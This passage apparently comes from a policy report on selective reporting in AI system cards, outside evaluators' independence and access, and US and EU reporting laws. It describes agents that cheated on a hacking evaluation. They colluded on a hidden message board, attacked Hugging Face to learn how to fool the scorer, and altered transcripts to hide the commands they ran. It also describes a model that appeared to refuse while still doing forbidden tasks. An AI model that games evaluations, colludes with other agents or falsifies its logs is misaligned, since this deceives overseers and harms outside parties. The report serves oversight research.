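This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Just under 21 developers hide a result, out of about 71 that are silent, which is 29%. The same calculation for other numbers of tested models gives:

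| Developers with a result | Cutoff | Silent without a result | Silent and hiding one | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.24 | 10 | 22 | 68% |
| 99 of 100 | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

As more developers test, fewer stay silent, and silence becomes more suspicious. From the first row to the second, the number of developers hiding a result hardly changes, but the number with an innocent explanation for their silence falls from 50 to 10. Developers with middling results (0.24 to 0.41) start to publish because outsiders think worse of those that don't. Wider testing therefore also helps readers judge the developers that still hide their results.

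What an omission suggests therefore depends on the test. Most leading American developers publish biology results, so it is a warning sign when one of them does not. Uplift trials are rare, so the absence of one is weak evidence that a developer is hiding anything. Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally, and may not even know that such a model exists. Charnock and colleagues describe the lack of transparency in this area as significant.

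The percentages depend on the example's assumption that chance determines who has a result. Real developers decide whether to run a test, and one that expects a bad result may skip the test so that it has nothing to hide. Untested models would then be less safe than average, and outsiders should think worse of silent developers than the example suggests, even though fewer of them would be hiding a result.

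However, Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that managers release unfavorable forecasts more often than these models predict. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they wait. Anthropic and OpenAI have published results that reflect badly on their AI models, so their silence on a particular test is somewhat less suspicious than silence from a company that publishes only good news.

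A developer may also be silent because it doesn't know about a problem. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026) on recent AI hacking incidents, nobody detected two of them when they happened.

If a developer is known to have run a test but says nothing about the result, the result may have been inconclusive rather than bad. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test occasionally fails to give a clear answer. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell the bad results from the unclear ones. Safety tests often give unclear results too, for example when they are saturated. Requiring every developer to run a test would therefore still let them hide some bad results, unless they also had to publish inconclusive ones.

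### Choosing among several tests

A developer can also mislead readers by running several tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of passing each of five independent tests. The chance that it fails all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the developer has at least one pass to publish about 97% of the time. The model passes all five only about 3% of the time.

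To see what a reader can learn from a pass, suppose also that half of all models are dangerous and that a safe model passes each test 90% of the time.

| What the reader knows | Safe models that manage this | Dangerous models that manage this | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed at least one test, which the developer picked afterwards | Almost 100% | 97% | 49% |
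| The model passed one test that the developer had named in advance | 90% | 50% | 36% |
| The model passed all five tests | 59% | 3% | 5% |

The reader started with a 50% chance that the model was dangerous, and a pass on a test that the developer picked after seeing the results barely changes that estimate. The same pass is much more informative if the developer committed to that test before seeing any results. Results from all five tests are more informative still. Requiring developers to report all five would be more sensible than requiring models to pass all five, which would reject 41% of safe models.

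Real tests are rarely independent. If all five tests measured exactly the same thing, a dangerous model would pass all of them or none, so choosing among them would not help the developer. Choosing is most misleading when the tests are varied or noisy, or when the developer can also choose among prompts, numbers of attempts and versions of the model.

If readers knew that all five tests had taken place, Grossman's argument would apply. They would assume that the model had failed the four tests the developer left out, so the omission would not mislead them. But developers rely so heavily on internal tests that outsiders often don't know what else a developer could have reported.

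### Unpublished antidepressant trials

Measuring selective publication is hard because it requires access to unpublished results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such results for drug trials, because companies must register with it every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, and then report the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with the articles in medical journals.

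| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Doctors who relied on the journals would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. According to the FDA, only 38 of 74 were positive, or 51%. The drugs' average effect appeared 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

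Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had not produced a clearly positive result. Anyone who assumed the worst about an unpublished trial would have been right almost every time, as Milgrom's argument implies. But doctors who read only the journals didn't know these trials existed, so they couldn't infer anything from the missing results.

The 11 trials that were published as positive show how a company can mislead even when it publishes its results. In each, the planned main result was not statistically significant. Nine articles left it out, which is selective reporting. Two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result, which is selective emphasis. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies or journal editors were responsible for the overall bias. AI developers publish their own system cards, so journal editors could not be responsible for a similar bias in them.

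*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. In the meantime, requirements to register trials (2005) and report their results (2007) had come in. Journals presented 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for the older drugs by the later paper's count. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved, but the bias had not disappeared. The new requirements probably helped, though the comparison can't prove it.

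The case of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, closely resembles the example of the five tests. The FDA had seven trials of the drug. Journals published the two positive trials and none of the five negative ones. The paper lists a public registry number for both positive trials but for none of the negative ones.

### Naming tests in advance

The FDA requires companies to state exactly how they will collect and analyse a trial's data before it starts. They must then report the results from those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. A company therefore can't run several trials and show the regulator only the best one, or switch to a more flattering measure afterwards.

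Before testing a new model, an AI developer could similarly publish a list of the tests it will run, with the measure, pass mark, number of attempts and tools for each. It could later report every result or explain why there is none. Outsiders would then know which results should exist, and this would remove much of the uncertainty in Dye's model. The developer wouldn't have to reveal dangerous questions, because the list could identify a test by its subject and length.

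An AI developer can run many tests privately, look at the scores and then announce the ones that went well as if they were still planned, whereas a drug company can hardly run a trial on hundreds of patients in secret and register it afterwards. A list of planned tests is therefore more credible if the developer publishes it before the model has finished training.

An AI developer usually benefits when a test finds no dangerous ability, so a test with too few attempts or poor tools works in its favour, whereas a drug company usually needs its trial to find a benefit and is hurt by one that is too small. To keep developers from benefiting from weak tests, they have to commit to a level of effort as well as name the test, and someone has to judge whether that level is adequate.

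AI tests go out of date faster than drug trials, so developers must be free to add new ones. Listing its tests in advance would not have stopped OpenAI from replacing ExploitBench when it tested Astra, as long as it still reported the ExploitBench score and explained why it no longer trusted that test.

Turner and colleagues could measure the bias in the journals only because the FDA had a far more complete record of the trials. Readers of system cards have no comparable record, so they can't calculate how much more reassuring the published results are than the full set.

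## Outside evaluators and who controls their findings

Third-party evaluators could supply some of the information that readers of system cards lack. But they usually depend on the developer for access to the model and time to test it, and sometimes for permission to publish. The more of this the developer controls, the less able evaluators are to correct its own account.

### Four parts of independence

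An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others:

- **Money and personal ties:** who pays for the work, what other business the evaluator does with the developer, and whether their staff are friends or former colleagues.
- **Choice of method:** whether the evaluator decides which tests to run and how hard to push the model.
- **Access:** how long the evaluator has, which versions of the model it can test, and which internal documents it can read.
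- **Freedom to publish:** whether the developer can delete, delay or reword the findings.

An outside evaluator is of little use to the public if it can't publish its findings, even if it takes no money from the developer. It also needs to see more than the finished product, or it may miss the most important facts.

A standard called AEF-1 covers all four. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent organisations working in the public interest, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Speakers at the forum's launch included staff from METR, RAND and SecureBio. AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Evaluators wrote it for themselves, so it doesn't oblige developers to give them anything.

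SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published its own rules for applying it. It asks developers for versions of a model without filters or refusal training, chooses its own methods, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

### Testing the model or checking the developer's tests

An outsider can run its own tests on a model or review the tests that the developer ran, and the two approaches catch different problems. The developer of Larch, the invented model, reported a hacking score of 10% after allowing one attempt and no tools, and left out a bad result on deception. An outsider that ran a stronger hacking test would find that Larch could solve 60% of the tasks, but it would learn about the deception only if it happened to test for that as well.

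A reviewer with access to the developer's files would find the single attempt and the missing score, but would not learn whether Larch is dangerously persuasive, because the developer never tested that. The Frontier Model Forum says that third-party assessments can both confirm a developer's claims and add independent methods and expertise.

Outside tests are much more common than outside reviews. In the Future of Life Institute's index, four of the nine developers reported an outside test of their flagship model, but none reported that outsiders had reviewed the developer's own tests of that model. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, is an example of what such a review can find.

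Evaluators sometimes get a written assurance instead. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, OpenAI once attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The attestation is some evidence, because OpenAI would have had to lie outright to hide a contradiction, but METR could not check it.

Developers may also name an evaluator without explaining its role. In its account of Grok 4.6, xAI cites LatchBio as an example of the outside evaluators whose work complements its own tests. Readers can't tell from the name alone who chose the tests or whether LatchBio was free to criticise the model.

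### Days instead of weeks

According to NPR, citing SecureBio's disclosure, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, but then got only four days. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 is appropriate for most evaluations.

Short periods are common:

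| Model | Outside evaluator | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Several | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | One week or less |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Four business days |

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design a test for something unexpected, or fix and repeat a test that failed. When SecureBio (2026) assessed GPT-5.5, three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, so it could not tell whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

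Developers have reasons to keep evaluations short. Their staff have to supervise the work, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator is testing an outdated version. A full evaluation would have taken four of the roughly ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. But an evaluator could start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. SecureBio had several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment, including one that OpenAI identified as representative of the launch model.

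Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluations are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a four-day test may not get to test the model at all. If it accepts, the company can truthfully say that outsiders tested the model. Readers who look up the AEF-1 disclosure can at least see how little time the evaluator had.

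### How deeply an evaluator can look

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes three depths of access to a model:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can learn | Main security concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with safeguards off | Whether ordinary prompting reveals a danger | Misuse of a version without safeguards |
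| Grey-box | Also see some internal values and train the model on its own data | A better estimate of the most the model can do | The evaluator could work out parts of the design |
| White-box | Also inspect and alter all the model's internal activity | Whether the model has abilities that prompts don't bring out | The evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model |

Most evaluators get only black-box access. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's evaluations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave SecureBio a clearer view of the models' abilities. As a result, however, the GPT-5.5 assessment could not show how often the finished product would refuse a dangerous request.

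Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer can read any questions sent through its servers and could, in principle, train its next model on them. SecureBio forbids such training. It also keeps a separate set of questions in reserve and regularly compares scores on the two sets. If a model scored 70% on the questions the developer may have seen and 50% on equally difficult reserved questions, the gap would suggest that the answers had leaked. This check gets weaker each time the evaluator sends the reserved questions to a developer's model.

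MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its own assets hidden from AVERI. The method relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process, and the pilot could not verify everything. If the method becomes cheap enough for routine use, evaluators could reuse good questions for much longer.

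### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they make the final decision about what their system cards include. An evaluator that wants the public to read its findings in its own words therefore has to publish them itself.

SecureBio does this, partly so that nobody can take its findings out of context. It shows the developer a draft, and the developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't have a result removed just for being unfavourable. If SecureBio cuts something, it states whether the cut materially affects its conclusions.

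SecureBio's reports contain findings that a developer might prefer to omit. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the harmless prompts correctly, so its safeguards rarely blocked legitimate work. SecureBio measured this only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group, too late to affect that release.

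GPT-5.5 had a different weakness. In some tests it refused a task but offered a safer alternative that contained much of what the request had asked for. In one group of runs, the model refused every time and still earned points for the forbidden task, so an evaluator that only counted refusals would have given these safeguards a perfect score.

A developer that controls publication can also choose which evaluator's report to publish, as it can choose among tests. If four evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, at least one will miss it about 59% of the time, and the developer can publish that report alone. A rule allowing every evaluator to publish would remove this advantage, even if the developer still chose whom to hire.

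### Fees, free computing and friendships

SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses whether they did. OpenAI paid for the work on GPT-5.5. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has also granted $17.2 million to a separate division of SecureBio that detects disease outbreaks. SecureBio published its criticisms of GPT-5.5 while that grant was still pending, which is good evidence that the prospect of money did not silence it. If SecureBio gradually softened its wording, that would be much harder to detect.

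Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. If three developers provide most of an evaluator's income, losing one could lead it to lay off several people.

METR avoids this problem by taking no payment from AI companies or their employees, though it gets free computing when it uses the companies' products. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that the free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". METR also shares a research centre with some AI lab staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

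Access to developers' models may matter to METR as much as money matters to a paid evaluator. A developer that disliked a report could stop inviting METR to test its models. METR has still publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and detailed serious misconduct by OpenAI's agents. Readers can give it credit for that, though they can't know which criticisms it softened or left out.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR calls this the first partnership of its kind in the field, and Sam Altman has said OpenAI is interested in a similar one. These evaluators could notice, for example, a test that staff ran and then dropped, which an outsider with four days and a stream of model outputs never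 would.

But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt its AI tools. It therefore has a commercial interest in Anthropic's products selling well, and a damaging safety report could reduce those sales. The companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict of interest. When NPR asked about it, Accenture pointed to the releases and Anthropic did not respond.

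This doesn't show that Accenture's work will be poor, and a large firm can survive losing one evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit can. But auditors face a similar conflict, and US law prohibits them from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Anthropic and Accenture could address some of the concern by publishing who can end the contract, whether the evaluators may publish without approval, and how Accenture separates them from its sales staff.

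### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In the inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, outsiders had unusually good access but limited control over publication. OpenAI let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigate how its agents had behaved, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI also let them use its models heavily to analyse the transcripts quickly.

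The agents were taking ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had unintentionally received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that:

- About 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.
- About 700 of them took part in the attack.
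- Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers mattered less.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.
- Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their "peers".

A single cheating rate in a system card could not have shown that the agents organised and divided the work. If each agent had cheated alone, stronger barriers around each one might have been enough. Because they worked together, a developer also has to watch for behaviour that appears only when many agents run at once. The report is a good example of what outsiders can contribute when they see detailed records.

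The transcripts were not fully reliable, because some agents had learned to make them show a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They could count only the alterations they detected, so the true share may be higher. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents seem to have been trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

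The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. Readers therefore learned a great deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's remedy would work.

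OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators reduced this problem by stating at the top that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so in the text. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made some changes to its structure, emphasis and tone. Such changes can be ordinary editing, but they can also introduce selective emphasis, and readers can't compare the drafts to check.

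A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access and editorial freedom like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI gave more access than evaluators usually get but kept some control over the text, which a crash investigator would not accept from an airline.

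METR wants later investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should ask whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry, roughly like the one it did at OpenAI, could establish the basic facts sooner.

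### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote in a post that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation confirmed this. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It has not said publicly what else they did.

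The researchers tell it differently:

- **Korbak** wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details about what he had said or when, and pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.
- **Balesni** wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups adds that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
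- **Wang** warned that remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may not be able to describe a leak without making it worse. But OpenAI could have given the researchers the details in private, and Korbak says it didn't. thezvi writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, which shows how little they trust OpenAI but isn't evidence of what happened.

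The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI's account is correct. METR relied on OpenAI staff to answer questions and collect data. An employee who doesn't know which answer might count as a breach has good reason to say less, and the evaluator would not know what it had missed. OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and letting staff check doubtful cases in advance without penalty.

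In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. According to thezvi, OpenAI says it strongly supports the actions the letter calls for. Whether METR gets comparable access after the next serious incident will be better evidence than either statement.

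### Tests that need no invitation

An evaluator can avoid negotiating with developers by testing models that are already commercially available. It can also ask every company's model the same questions, so its results are easier to compare than those in system cards.

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 is an example of such a comparison, although it also relied on early access to that model. In a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the time, GPT-5.4 35% and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%. These rates don't show which product is safer, because OpenAI had switched off its filters for GPT-5.5.

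An evaluator that writes its own test also sets the criterion, just as a developer does. SecureBio, for example, decides which biology prompts a model should refuse, and another evaluator may consider some of those prompts ordinary research. But an evaluator that applies the same criterion to every company's model has less room to favour one of them.

Tests of models on sale start after the public has access and cover only the released version, with its safeguards on. If a model refuses nine questions in ten, the evaluator has to estimate its ability from the few it answers. An outsider with an ordinary account can't measure what the model would do if someone stole it and removed the refusals, or test models that a company uses only internally.

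### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a way to state how much an outside finding is worth. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI to help set standards for such audits, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system.
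- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company, such as how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** remove more of the assumptions an auditor has to make. At the top level, it could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

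*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and says the leading companies should reach AAL-2 soon. When it came out in January 2026, AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The labels would make vague claims easier to interpret. For instance, each signatory to the White House accord promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but an audit at any of the four levels would seem to satisfy that promise.

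The proposal also includes rules to keep auditors independent. They would disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw the accreditation, as a US board does for accounting firms. If these rules had applied to Accenture, the announcement would at least have disclosed the firm's other business with Anthropic.

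Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The proposal deserves scrutiny because some of these organisations could gain work or influence from more auditing, but it should not be dismissed, since these contributors also know from experience what evaluators lack.

**A shortage of people** is the most immediate objection. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, said that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse, because a waiting period excludes people who have recently worked on frontier models. Auditors could ease the shortage by forming mixed teams, in which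 former company staff explain the systems and people without such ties write the conclusions. Academics and government agencies can also do some of the work.

Deeper access also creates a security risk. An evaluator given a model version without safeguards could misuse it or lose control of it, and one that works for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests protections that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything the evaluator opens, and sensitive documents that never leave a supervised room. Anthropic was willing to give Accenture's staff access like an employee's, so it evidently considers the risk manageable for a partner it trusts. The company would struggle to argue that the same protections could never work for an auditor it had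 not chosen.

Evaluators admit that the science is immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test setting. An auditor might therefore certify a model as safe based on tests that can't show that it is, and the certificate could make the public more confident than the evidence warrants.

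This objection applies strongly to auditors' verdicts on whether a model is safe, but much less to checks on what a developer did. An auditor doesn't need a mature science to find out how many attempts a hacking test allowed, whether staff ran a deception test but left out the score, or whether the released model is the one they tested. These findings could also stay valid longer than a verdict on a model, which *Frontier AI Auditing* warns may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. The paper proposes stating the conditions under which each finding holds and withdrawing the finding automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

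## What regulators receive and what the public can see

Outside evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees to show them, but governments can demand more. In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to report on their tests, and that August the EU gained the power to fine developers. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect later. The US federal government has also set up its own tests. Much of what officials learn is not made public, so a regulator may have a detailed record of a model's tests while the public has only a summary.

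### Five regimes compared

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI laws, 2025). Smaller frontier developers have to publish little more than basic facts about each model, such as its release date and languages.

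New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from SB 53. New York rewrote its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws share a "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

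The relevant part of the EU Code of Practice is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The fifth regime is the US federal framework, which the White House completed in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

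| Regime | Who picks the tests | What goes to government | What is published | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developer | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Attorney General, through the courts; no required audit | $1 million per violation |
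| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; a statement of ownership | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | A new state office; Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audit from January 2028) | Developer | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Independent auditor, every year; Attorney General, through the courts | As in New York |
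| EU AI Act with the Code (enforceable since August 2026) | Developer, but it must cover four named risks | A full report on each model, with all relevant results | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | AI Office; independent evaluators, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US federal framework (completed August 2026) | Government | Access to models before release | No known requirement | Government | None, because it is voluntary |

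The American fines are small for companies of this size. A large developer by definition has revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Under the EU figures, which come from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

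### What developers still decide

SB 53 addresses late and missing cards. A large developer must publish its summaries before or when it deploys a new model, and "deploy" includes making the model available to others for use. Google could hardly have justified a late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro under this law by calling the model a preview. xAI could not lawfully have released a model like Grok 4 without a report if the model was large enough to be covered.

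The law requires the report to summarise the assessments a developer made under its own framework, so a narrow framework leads to a narrow report. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, security and the use of third parties, but the law doesn't require a particular approach to any of them.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the report further. Besides a minimum level of casualties or damage, it requires that a model do one of three things:

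- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Sycophancy, bias and emotional reliance therefore fall outside the scope of SB 53. Read literally, the law also excludes cyberattacks in which a human hacker directs the model at every step. Developers test for this kind of misuse, but SB 53 may not require them to publish the results.

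The developer also decides when it has changed a model enough to need a new report, because its framework defines what counts as a "substantially modified" version. That allows gaps like the missing biology results that Mahajan and his co-author noted for GPT-5.4 Pro.

If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This could make it harder to drop an inconvenient threshold quietly. xAI's June 2026 framework doesn't explain why the company removed its numerical limits, though a developer may publish its justification elsewhere. The law sets no standard for a good justification.

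SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This is the law's main protection against selective reporting, but it can also favor developers that test less thoroughly. A developer that runs both a weak hacking test and a strong one, then publishes only the reassuring result, risks breaking the law. The legal risk is lower if it ran only the weak test, because it may honestly believe the result.

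The developer of Larch, the invented model, had problems with four of its five tests. If it were a large developer in California that had also signed the EU Code, its duties would differ as follows:

| Larch's test | Duty under SB 53 | Duty under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion, which the developer never tested | None, because the harm is outside the definition | Assess it, because harmful manipulation is a required risk |
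| Hacking, with one attempt and no tools | Summarise the 10% result, if the framework calls for the test | Test again with the effort a real attacker could make, and report the method |
| Deception in 20% of cases, which the card left out | Summarise the result, if the framework calls for the test | Report it, because deception is relevant to loss of control |
| Jailbreaks, with 99% in the summary and 70% in an appendix | Avoid a misleading summary | Report both results |

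The EU Code is stricter, but its column describes what the developer must give the AI Office, so a member of the public might learn no more about Larch than in California.

The EU also still lets developers define what level of risk is acceptable. But for each of the four required risks, they must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Without numerical limits, xAI's current framework might not meet the requirement that tiers be measurable.

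New York's law could become stricter without another legislative vote. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the law created an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The office can consider extra reporting or publication duties if they would improve safety and transparency. For example, it could ask developers to state how many attempts and which tools they allowed in each test.

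### Outside checks in the EU and Illinois

The AI Act itself lets a developer use either insiders or outsiders for its tests, but the Code is stricter for companies that sign it. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment it carries out before release. This applies to each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions:

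- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model with regard to that risk.
- The signatory searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception requires the signatory to show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. Suppose Larch went through the full process and scored 45% on virology. A successor that scored 44%, and did no better on the other tests, could skip outside evaluation for biology, but one that scored 60% could not.

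Companies usually release a new flagship model when it is more capable than the last, so a signatory must normally get an outside evaluation for it. A company could not easily use a rival's model as the reference either, because it would need to know a great deal about that model's design and safeguards, which rivals rarely share.

The second exception is easier to abuse because few organisations have the necessary skills and the signatory judges which of them are qualified. But the signatory must explain in its report to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator, so an official can challenge a half-hearted search for one.

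The Code also requires access after release, on terms that few evaluators have been able to negotiate. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, a signatory must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory can't train on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules. It also can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing them would increase the risk.

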